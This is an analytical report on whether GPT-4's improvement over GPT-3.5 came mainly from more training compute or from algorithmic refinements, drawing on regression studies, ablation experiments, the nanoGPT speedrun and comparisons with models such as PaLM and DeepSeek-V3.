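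*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its author, Scher, took 13 levels on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, Scher tracked the least compute that had been enough to reach it and fitted a line through those records over time. The weighted average of the lines is roughly a 60-fold fall in required compute per year. The median is 16-fold, and individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

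Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly developers find ways to use less compute to reach a level that some model has already reached. One way is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. OpenAI could not do this with GPT-4 because no model of that level existed yet. The records in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also begin with GPT-4, the first model in the data to pass any of the four lowest levels. GPT-3.5 is left out of the calculation because it has a score but no compute estimate. The result therefore describes how other developers caught up with GPT-4 and provides little information about how OpenAI reached that level.

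### Allowing for differences between developers

None of these studies allows for the possibility that some developers simply have better methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, added this to the regression. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, all with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their equation was

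ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. A model at 50% has log-odds of zero, and ten times the compute would take it to 0.79, or 69%. The period term covers improvements that all developers shared, and the developer term covers each company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model.

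Shared improvements between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. That is about 3.4 times a year, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, which is close to the 2024 estimate. But the result depends on which models are included. The coefficients for the 122 models from major developers imply a factor of 2.2, and those for the larger half of that group imply 51. In the full sample, all of the shared gain came between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, which does not look like progress at a fixed yearly rate.

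At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues credit compute with 80–90% of performance. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3, while the remainder specific to GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3. This result strongly supports the scale account, but they estimate that compute grew about 5,000-fold over this interval, whereas it grew perhaps eightfold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As with GPT-3, such a large increase in compute makes the share of other factors small.

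### The rates applied to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The algorithmic share of the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is the number of doublings in algorithmic efficiency divided by the total number of doublings in efficiency and compute. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, 5 months of progress is 5/8 = 0.625 of a doubling. An eightfold increase in compute is 3 doublings, so the algorithmic share is 0.625 ÷ 3.625, or about 17%.

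The next table repeats this calculation for two rates, two intervals, and growth in compute from 3-fold to 17-fold, the range implied by the uncertainty about GPT-4's compute.

| Rate | Interval | Efficiency gain | Doublings of efficiency | Share if compute grew 8 times | Share if 3 times | Share if 17 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 8 months (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 5 months | 1.5 times | 0.63 | 17% | 28% | 13% |
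| Halving every 8 months | 12 months | 2.8 times | 1.50 | 33% | 49% | 27% |
| 6 times a year (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 5 months | 2.1 times | 1.08 | 26% | 40% | 21% |
| 6 times a year | 12 months | 6 times | 2.58 | 46% | 62% | 39% |

When compute increases eightfold, it has the larger share in every row. Algorithms have the larger share only with the faster rate, the longer interval and the smallest increase in compute. One reading of the training dates allows an interval of thirteen months, which would add at most two points to the 12-month figures.

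The choice of interval matters about as much as the choice of rate. Code-davinci-002 and GPT-4 were publicly released twelve months apart, and both studies by Ho and colleagues date models by release. But GPT-4 finished pre-training seven months before its release, and its pre-training recipe could not improve during those months. For pre-training, the better interval is therefore the time between the ends of the two runs, which was probably five to seven months.

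Statistical uncertainty in the rates widens the range further. With compute up eightfold over 12 months, the 2024 study's 95% interval puts the algorithms' share of the gain at 22–47%. The 2025 study's range of 1 to 50 times a year gives a share of 0% to 65%, and the slower rate of 1.8 times a year, from before April 2024, gives 22%. MIRI's rates of 16 and 60 times a year would give 57% and 66%, if catch-up were the right thing to measure.

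In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, the terms for period and developer cancel out, because ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both came from the same developer in the first of its three periods. That leaves only compute and the remainder. The regression predicts a rise of 0.71 in the log-odds for an eightfold increase in compute. On the original MMLU, the rise from 70.0 to 86.4 is an increase of 1.10 in the log-odds after a correction for guessing. If the same equation held for that test, compute would explain 65% of the gain. With the weaker effect of compute that Mertens and colleagues found among large models from major developers, it would explain only 38%. The regression uses scores from MMLU-Pro, a different test, so neither percentage deserves much weight, but the lower one means that the regressions do not all attribute most of the gain to compute for this pair.

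To match an eightfold increase in compute over twelve months, OpenAI's algorithms would have had to improve by a factor of 8 a year. That is faster than the central estimates from both studies by Ho and colleagues but well within the uncertainty of the later one. Over five months, the required rate rises to a factor of nearly 150 a year, more than double the higher of MIRI's two figures. The refinement account therefore requires either the longer interval or a burst of unusually fast progress at OpenAI.

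### How well the method suits this pair

Such a burst is possible because improvements arrive unevenly, which an average rate hides. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer alone was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, or nearly two years of average progress. They also state that their method cannot give reliable results over short periods. The 17% in the table is therefore what an average five months would have produced, and the five months in which OpenAI prepared GPT-4 may have differed.

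OpenAI may also have been better than average at using compute. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, its models used compute about ten times more efficiently than those of small developers, although the margin of error is so wide that the true advantage could be zero. But a constant lead would have helped both models equally, so it would explain part of the gain only if it grew between the two runs. Similarly, if secrecy meant that OpenAI's methods always appeared in published models a year late, the field's rate of progress would still match OpenAI's.

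Evidence about the rate of algorithmic progress at the leading companies is limited. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of both studies, compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used the same amount of training compute but does far better on MMLU. The rate works out at 2 to 5 times a year, based on the non-reasoning GPT models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4 times a year. Both figures are close to the rates in the table. Over twelve months, a rate of 2 to 5 times a year would give algorithms a share of 25–44%.

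Individual models vary much more than these averages. Mertens and colleagues found that among models from the same developer, after adjusting for compute and date, the top tenth used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the bottom tenth. An eightfold difference in efficiency between two OpenAI models would not be unusual given that spread. Some of the spread must come from specialised models and errors in the compute figures, so it probably exaggerates the differences between general-purpose models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

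The date in a regression also captures everything else that changed over time. All these studies count better training data as algorithmic progress, as this report does, and Anson Ho now thinks that data may account for most of the measured gains. Newer models may also have seen more of the test questions during training, and researchers may have adopted more favourable ways of testing. Neither change improves efficiency, but both would make algorithms look more important than they were. On the other hand, the 2024 study enters parameters and tokens separately, so it attributes the benefit of a better balance between them to scale, whereas this report counts that benefit as a refinement. The experiments in the next section also suggest that efficiency gains depend on the scale of the run, which none of these equations takes into account.

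Errors in the compute figures also affect the result. Mertens and colleagues took the sizes of large proprietary models from a website that estimates them, and used these to estimate GPT-4.5's compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A commenter on Scher's post assumed 2 × 10²⁶, a twentieth as much. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without those models and still found that compute was the main driver at the frontier. A regression is also partly circular if it includes models such as GPT-4 Turbo, whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores.

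The most serious objection is that a company decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how good its methods are (Whitfill 2025, *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*). If companies with better methods also train on more data, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to the data, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they train on less because they need less, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and as 93% when it was −0.5.

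Whitfill suspects that the 2024 estimate is too high. The exponent on D was about 0.37 in the Chinchilla experiments, which held the recipe fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 regression. If this bias produced the smaller value, more data helps about nine times as much as the regression implies, and the rate of algorithmic progress is overstated about ninefold. The share of algorithms over 12 months would then drop from 33% to 5%. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference in exponents to the sizes of the models in their data, and Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass. Anson Ho nevertheless described the criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill suggests running experiments in which researchers, rather than companies, decide which model gets the better recipe and which gets more compute.

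## Experiments that measure individual improvements

Whitfill recommends controlled experiments in which researchers train two models that differ in one respect and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. The ratio of these amounts is the change's compute-equivalent gain. For example, if a new optimiser needs half as much compute as the old one to reach a given loss, its gain is 2.

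Experiments on individual improvements cover many of the changes that OpenAI could have made in GPT-4, but on far smaller models. Their results support a few large changes more than a long list of small ones. Small gains overlap when a developer combines them, and some of the largest gains grow with the size of the training run.

### The arithmetic of small gains

GPT-4's training compute was, on the central estimates, eight times GPT-3.5's. A hundred independent improvements that each make training 2.1% more efficient would match that increase, since

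1.021¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8.

So would three that each double efficiency. Altman's "small wins" could therefore equal the growth in compute without any of them being impressive.

The combined gain from several improvements can be smaller than the product of their individual gains because the improvements overlap. A better optimiser and a better-tuned learning rate (the size of the steps in which the optimiser moves the parameters) may both fix the same slow start to training, so a team that has one gains less from the other. Gains can also shrink as models grow. Researchers look for improvements in small runs because they take less compute, and a change that saves 20% of the compute in a small network may save only 2% in a large one.

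Suppose overlap and shrinkage together leave a fraction s of each gain, measured on a log scale. The hundred improvements then multiply efficiency by 8ˢ instead of 8. If s is two thirds, the result is 4, and OpenAI would need 150 such improvements to reach 8. If s is one quarter, the result is 1.7, and it would need 400. Altman spoke of "hundreds" of improvements, so even an s as low as one quarter would not rule out his account.

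Time is a tighter limit, because if OpenAI had two to four months between the two runs for new refinements, it would have needed roughly one a day to reach a hundred, unless it had held many back from the GPT-3.5 test run. Gains of 2.1% are also hard to detect. Under the Chinchilla law, a gain of that size would lower the loss by only about 0.002 in a test run of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and chance differences between runs could hide a change that small or be mistaken for one.

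### What happens when improvements are combined

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues had estimated by regression. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a current transformer with an older version and retrained the model, which had 3.6 million parameters. They measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach.

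| Component | Newer and older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of the tokens | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, the non-linear step in each layer | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
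| Schedule for the learning rate | Several common schedules compared | Under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues then built a "retro" transformer that combined the older normalisation, position encoding, activation function and schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient. It was only 1.33 times as efficient, so s was 0.23. In a wider comparison that included the switch from an older design to the transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7 but the measured gain was 7.9, so s was 0.67.

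They explain the shortfall with a comparison to cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so someone who tested it that way would overrate the modern engine. Researchers may likewise overrate a modern component when they test it by putting the old one into a modern network.

The size of the overlap is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs. Comparing individual training curves instead gives 2.7, which raises s to 0.78. For the wider comparison, the same method gives 5.9 and an s of 0.58.

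The results in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggest a similar amount of overlap between improvements to models and improvements to data. Patel and Han paired a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 2025 data was worth 12.0 times the compute and the 2025 model recipe 3.7 times, which multiply to 44. But the joint gain they report, 1.57 times a year, comes to about 15 over the six years, so s is 0.71. Patel and Han call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because simply adding their effects explains most of the variation in test scores, but their joint figure suggests considerable overlap.

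*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reproduces results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system, as its developers added six techniques one by one for fine-tuning a version with 1 billion parameters and choosing among its answers. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, an improvement equivalent to about six times the training compute. Three of the techniques lowered the score slightly when they were added. Two of the others together raised it by 5.6 points, slightly more than the whole net gain, so at least in this case, most of the techniques made little difference.

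### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The measured gain of 7.9 is a tiny fraction of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues also included estimates from other studies for three improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying by these factors raised the total to 76, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

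They suspected that some improvements were worth more in larger runs. To check, they compared the transformer with the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, a leading design for language models before the transformer arrived in 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM, and fitted the formula

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

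where 1.9 is the irreducible loss and C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's lead widens as compute grows. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times less to reach 4.4. The exponent for the retro transformer was 0.089, almost the same as for the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that the minor changes since 2017 are worth about as much in large runs as in small ones.

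They also calculated the gain from adopting the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens in place of an earlier rule, published in 2020 by OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan. The Kaplan rule put too much of any extra compute into parameters, an error that costs more as runs grow. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the gains were:

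- 352 for replacing the LSTM with a transformer sized by the Kaplan rule
- 3.7 for moving from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6 for everything else, mostly mixture of experts

The product is about 3,360, within a factor of 6.5 of the regression estimate. On a log scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of it.

The 88% figure depends on extrapolating to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 60,000 times the compute of the largest transformer run in the experiments. Widening or narrowing the gap between the exponents by a quarter puts the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, although the same two algorithmic changes still account for most of it. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, so a better-tuned one might also narrow the gap. Epoch AI nevertheless takes seriously the possibility that much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few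 such algorithmic changes.

These results make it harder to divide the gain between scale and refinement. Suppose a new recipe multiplies effective compute by 1.5 at GPT-3.5's compute and by 3 at GPT-4's, which is eight times larger. Together, the recipe and the added compute multiply effective compute by 24. If the recipe changes first, it contributes a factor of 1.5, or 13% of the gain on a log scale. If compute grows first, the recipe contributes a factor of 3, or 35%. The log-scale split is the same in either order only when a refinement is worth the same factor at every scale. Here the difference of 22 percentage points belongs to both causes, since neither would have produced it alone.

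A change whose benefit grows with scale can also look like a stream of new ideas. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, analyses figures from what appears to be an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400-fold for developers whose compute grew with the field, but only 155-fold for those who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from an old invention becoming more useful as developers used more compute.

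GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both transformers, so the switch from the LSTM cannot explain the difference between them, which matters when applying the rates from the regression studies. Without that switch, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues count multiply efficiency by 9.6 (3.7 × 2.6) over the six years from 2017 to 2023, or 1.46 times a year. This is close to the 1.57 that Patel and Han measured for models and data together. At either rate, refinements would have multiplied efficiency by only 1.2 to 1.6 over the five to twelve months between the two models. If compute grew eightfold, they would account for 7–18% of the gain.

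Those shares are probably too low. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes to data, and Patel and Han point out that their runs were too small to show many gains that appear only at scale. Both groups also worked from published methods. OpenAI may have had better ones or adopted several published ones at once.

### Improvements available to OpenAI by 2022

OpenAI could have adopted several known improvements between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The public does not know which ones it used, or in which model it first used them.

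Rebalancing parameters and tokens is the easiest improvement to quantify, because the Chinchilla law gives the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss. Taken literally, the Kaplan rule would have put GPT-3's compute into a network of about 510 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, using 11 times the compute needed for its loss. OpenAI actually chose 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, a much more balanced split. GPT-3 used 3.0 times the compute needed for its loss according to the Chinchilla law's original coefficients, or 1.6 times according to the corrected coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues.

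If GPT-3.5 trained on the estimated 2.5 trillion tokens, the original coefficients imply that it used 1.4 times as much compute as necessary, and the corrected ones imply that it was almost exactly at the optimum. Rebalancing could then have given GPT-4 at most a 1.4-fold compute advantage. The advantage could have been between 1.6-fold and 3.0-fold only if GPT-3.5 trained on as little text as GPT-3.

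The gain from better tuning is harder to measure. A training run has many hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before it starts. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, published a way to find good hyperparameter values on a small network and transfer them to a large one. The technique is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it developed methods that behave the same way at small and large scales, but OpenAI has not said that it used this one for GPT-4.

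*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing only the learning rate in the GPT-3 recipe made training up to twice as fast. This shows that one ordinary setting can matter as much as an architectural invention. The network had about 100 million parameters, however, so the result does not show how badly tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 was at full size.

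Estimates of the gain from mixture of experts vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons with ordinary networks and settled on at most a twofold gain for the same training compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a later study of how such models scale, predicts a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, growing with compute. Forethought cites another study that found a twentyfold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

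The higher figures come from designs that are probably better than GPT-4's. The predicted gain of 7 is for a network with many small experts that activates 3.1% of them for each token. The leaked design of GPT-4 has 16 large experts and activates two, or 12.5%. If the gain depended only on that percentage and followed a simple power law, a gain of 7 at 3.1% would correspond to about 3 at 12.5%. A gain of 2 or 3 therefore seems reasonable for GPT-4, if it was a mixture of experts and GPT-3.5 was not. GPT-4's larger training run might raise the gain.

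### Better data

Developers collect far more web text than they use and filter out what looks like junk. According to Gundlach and colleagues' review, most older public web datasets differ in efficiency by no more than a factor of 3 at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, while one from 2024 reportedly gives a tenfold gain. Newer datasets aren't always better, though. In Patel and Han's tests, a collection called the Pile did worse than the 2019 collection it was meant to improve on. The Pile contains a lot of computer code, patents and legal opinions, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

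A filter that works well in a small experiment may be too strict for a large run. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested this on models that match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million examples. With enough compute to process 32 million examples, keeping only the best 10–20% of the pool worked best. At 640 million, looser filters worked better, because a strict one left so little data that the model had to repeat it many times.

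Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found the same pattern in language models. They took 670 million tokens of raw web text and applied five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text after enough passes over it. When Mohri and colleagues added documents whose words they had shuffled, the larger models still learned something from them.

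Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, training without any filtering might become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is nearly 50,000 times GPT-4's estimated compute, so filtering should still have helped GPT-4 if OpenAI had plenty of raw text. If its supply was much smaller, strict filtering would have helped less. According to the leak, OpenAI trained GPT-4 for only two passes over its text. This suggests that repetition was not yet a serious problem, since in earlier work cited by Mohri and colleagues, the returns from repeating text diminished only after about four passes.

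The estimates for these improvements, as they might apply to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, are:

| Improvement | Possible gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing parameters and tokens | 1.0–1.4, or 1.6–3.0 if GPT-3.5 trained on only 300 billion tokens | Chinchilla law with both sets of coefficients |
| Tuning the learning rate | Up to 2 | A model with about 100 million parameters |
| Mixture of experts | About 2, perhaps 3 | Published comparisons and a rough adjustment for GPT-4's design |
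| Selecting better web text | Up to 3 | Differences among most older public datasets |

Gains of 2x from mixture of experts, 3x from better text and 1.4x from rebalancing multiply to 8.4x, enough to match the growth in compute. Raising that product to the power s = 0.67 to account for overlap reduces it to 4.2x. A more cautious estimate, which lowers the data gain to 1.5x and leaves out rebalancing, gives 3x before adjusting for overlap. Refinements would then account for about a third of the total gain on a log scale. But these estimates depend on two or three large changes, all of which would have to be new in GPT-4.

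Some improvements in the recipe may have mattered because they made large runs possible. Patel and Han argue that this was the main value of model research in these years. For example, many changes to normalisation and initial settings stop large networks from becoming unstable during training. Small experiments show almost no benefit from such a change because small networks are stable without it, but a large run could fail to finish without it. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), a researcher's blog post, similarly describes 2022–2024 as largely a period of scaling up models and data.

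### InstructGPT and the limits of a single figure

Post-training produced the largest compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues found. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT project fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then trained it further on human rankings of its replies. Fine-tuning on the examples improved raters' opinion of the replies more than making the model 30 times larger did. Training on the rankings multiplied the compute-equivalent gain by more than 130, bringing the total to more than 3,900. The two steps together used about 0.3% of GPT-3's training compute.

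On three other tests, two of summarisation and one of truthfulness, InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a more than 130-fold gain. On many standard language benchmarks there was no gain. A single refinement can thus be worth a factor of 3,900 or nothing, depending on the test. Davidson and colleagues add that the preference figure overstates the gain, because OpenAI had trained the model to win exactly those comparisons. A figure can also be high simply because extra pre-training compute does little for the task.

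InstructGPT-style post-training accounts for little of the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, because all the GPT-3.5 models except the base model already had it.

OpenAI listed chain-of-thought prompting for GPT-4's score on GSM-8K but not for GPT-3.5's. Davidson and colleagues report that, on this test, such prompting improved the score of a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than making the model nine times larger did. GPT-4's whole increase in training compute was also about ninefold. They found smaller gains from the prompting in more recent models, however. On HumanEval, a programming test, they report that GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 did with basic prompting when a program let GPT-3.5 test and revise its own code. This used about 80 times as much computation per problem as a single attempt. On some tests, then, the way people use a model can affect its score as much as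 the choice between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that such gains diminish when developers combine several improvements on the same task, but they found too few studies of combinations to measure the effect.

### Public tests of compounding

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record builds on the last, so overlap between improvements is already in the results. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records and their causes:

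| New record | Main change | Speed-up over the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| 31.4 minutes | Learning rate and rotary position encoding | 1.43 |
| 24.9 minutes | New optimiser, Muon | 1.26 |
| 22.3 minutes | Improvements to Muon | 1.12 |
| 15.2 minutes | Several changes to the architecture | 1.47 |
| 13.1 minutes | Muon's work spread across the chips | 1.16 |
| 12.0 minutes | Newer version of the software | 1.09 |
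| 10.8 minutes | Separate input and output token tables | 1.11 |
| 8.2 minutes | Extra connections and other changes to the network | 1.32 |
| 7.8 minutes | Less precise number format | 1.05 |

The time fell from 45 to 7.8 minutes, a factor of 5.8. The work-sharing, the software update and the number format contributed a factor of 1.33, mostly by making the chips do the same work faster, which counts as scale under the definitions used here. The other six records changed how the network learns and contributed a factor of 4.3.

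By early 2026, the record had fallen to 95.2 seconds, 28 times faster than at the start. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system, also called Aster, set this record by cutting 1.6% from the previous time, and that two other AI systems had earlier contributed gains of 0.9% and 1.3%. These gains are close to the 2.1% in the opening calculation. At 1.6% per step, reaching a factor of eight would take about 130 steps. Aster's improvement was also an engineering gain, since it came from moving data through memory more efficiently and avoiding unnecessary calculations.

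The speedruns are the best public evidence that modest improvements can compound into a large one. But contestants can adapt every choice to one small model, one dataset and one target, and their changes don't have to work at a larger scale. The baseline was also poorly tuned, since the first record came partly from adjusting the learning rate.

Developers of new optimisers often claim to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues compared ten of these optimisers with AdamW on models from about 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters, carefully tuning the settings of each optimiser to make the comparison fairer. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. On a log scale, the drop from 1.4 to 1.1 gives an s of only 0.28.

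Muon cut the speedrun record by a fifth when it first appeared. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a large language model, so developers do not think it works only in small models. Yet in tests by Wen and colleagues, its advantage fell from a factor of about 1.3 in the smallest model to 1.1 in the largest. GPT-4 has an estimated 280 billion active parameters, more than 200 times as many as the largest model they tested. The advantage might stop shrinking before that size, or it might disappear.

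No published experiment has tested the changes OpenAI made between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI could run one fairly cheaply by training small models of several sizes with each recipe. If the performance gap between the two recipes stayed constant as the models grew, it would give a direct estimate of how much the refinements contributed.

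## Later models trained with more or less compute than GPT-4

Outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4 with less compute or older methods, but they can compare it with models that other developers trained using many combinations of compute and methods. These comparisons make it likely that a developer in 2022 needed far more training compute than GPT-3.5 used to reach GPT-4's level. By the end of 2024, algorithmic refinements could replace most of that compute. The evidence that compute alone would have been enough is weaker, since at least one model trained with more compute than GPT-4 scored slightly below it.

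### Models of 2022 and 2023

Google published PaLM in April 2022, about a month after the date usually given for the release of the GPT-3.5 base model. *Compute-intensive models* puts PaLM's training compute at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the estimate for GPT-3.5. The PaLM figure is much more reliable because Google disclosed the chips, hours and utilisation. PaLM scored 69.3% on MMLU, and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%.

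If the estimate for GPT-3.5 is right, it and PaLM used the same compute and scored less than a point apart, so OpenAI's recipe at that time was probably not far ahead of Google's. Google got this result despite splitting its compute poorly between model size and training data. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, only 1.4 per parameter. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a balanced run would have reached the same loss with about 60% of the compute.

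Falcon-180B comes closest to repeating GPT-3.5's training run with later public methods. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in the United Arab Emirates, released it in September 2023. It had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The usual estimates for GPT-3.5 are 175 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens. The institute ranked Falcon-180B behind GPT-4 in its announcement.

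xAI's Grok-1 is less useful as a test. xAI reported in November 2023 that Grok-1 beat every other model "in its compute class", including the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and lost only to models trained with significantly more data and compute. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP relies partly on that comparison and assumes that Grok-1 used less compute than the models that beat it, which is close to assuming what the test is supposed to show.

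No public evidence shows any model of 2022 or 2023 matching GPT-4 with much less compute. Google's PaLM 2, released in May 2023, used about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to leaked figures, a third of GPT-4's estimate. Inflection-2 used about 10²⁵, nearly half. Inflection called it the second most capable language model in the world in November 2023. Companies selling a rival product had every reason to claim parity with GPT-4 if they could, so their admissions carry some weight. Google did claim new records on 30 of 32 benchmarks for Gemini Ultra that December, but Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used more than twice GPT-4's compute. (That estimate also rests partly on benchmark scores.)

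Inflection's next model, Inflection-2.5, came closer to GPT-4. In March 2024 the company reported that it reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance on a range of tests with 40% of the compute, whereas Inflection-1 had reached about 72% with 4%. Ten times the compute, together with the refinements Inflection had made in between, therefore raised the score by about 22 percentage points. At that rate, Inflection would still have needed about three quarters of GPT-4's compute to match it a year after its release. This is only a rough estimate, because Inflection chose the tests itself.

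But the rivals also lacked OpenAI's training recipe, which may have held them back. This explanation is less likely because PaLM performed about as well as GPT-3.5. If refinements contributed as much as the eightfold growth in compute, OpenAI's recipe must have gone from roughly as efficient as Google's to about eight times as efficient by August 2022.

In a company podcast about the later GPT-4.5, quoted at length in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, an OpenAI employee said that up to GPT-4 they had been "largely just in a compute-constrained environment", and that this was where the research effort had gone. The speaker was contrasting GPT-4 with a later model limited partly by data, and did not discuss how much refinements had contributed. Still, if compute was the main constraint, it is hard to see how OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 with an eighth as much compute.

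### DeepSeek-V3

Some later models matched GPT-4 with far less compute. The clearest case is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives MMLU scores for its base model and two other open base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

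| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ (estimate) | 175 billion (guess) | 2.5 trillion (implied) | 70.0 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 280 billion (leak) | 13 trillion (leak) | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 84.4 |
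| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3–4.6 × 10²⁴ | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 87.1 |

The lower compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Epoch AI calculated the higher one from DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 30%. The two would agree if actual utilisation was about 22%. By these estimates, the run used 16–22% of GPT-4's estimated compute and only 1.3 to 1.8 times GPT-3.5's.

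DeepSeek's training run is the closest public equivalent to the imagined experiment of training a model with a newer recipe and GPT-3.5's compute. It shows that a model can reach GPT-4's MMLU score with not much more compute than GPT-3.5 used. If OpenAI had the 25,000 A100 chips that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4, it could have performed the run's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2022 in about 12 days at 40% utilisation, but it would have needed DeepSeek's methods and data, which did not yet exist.

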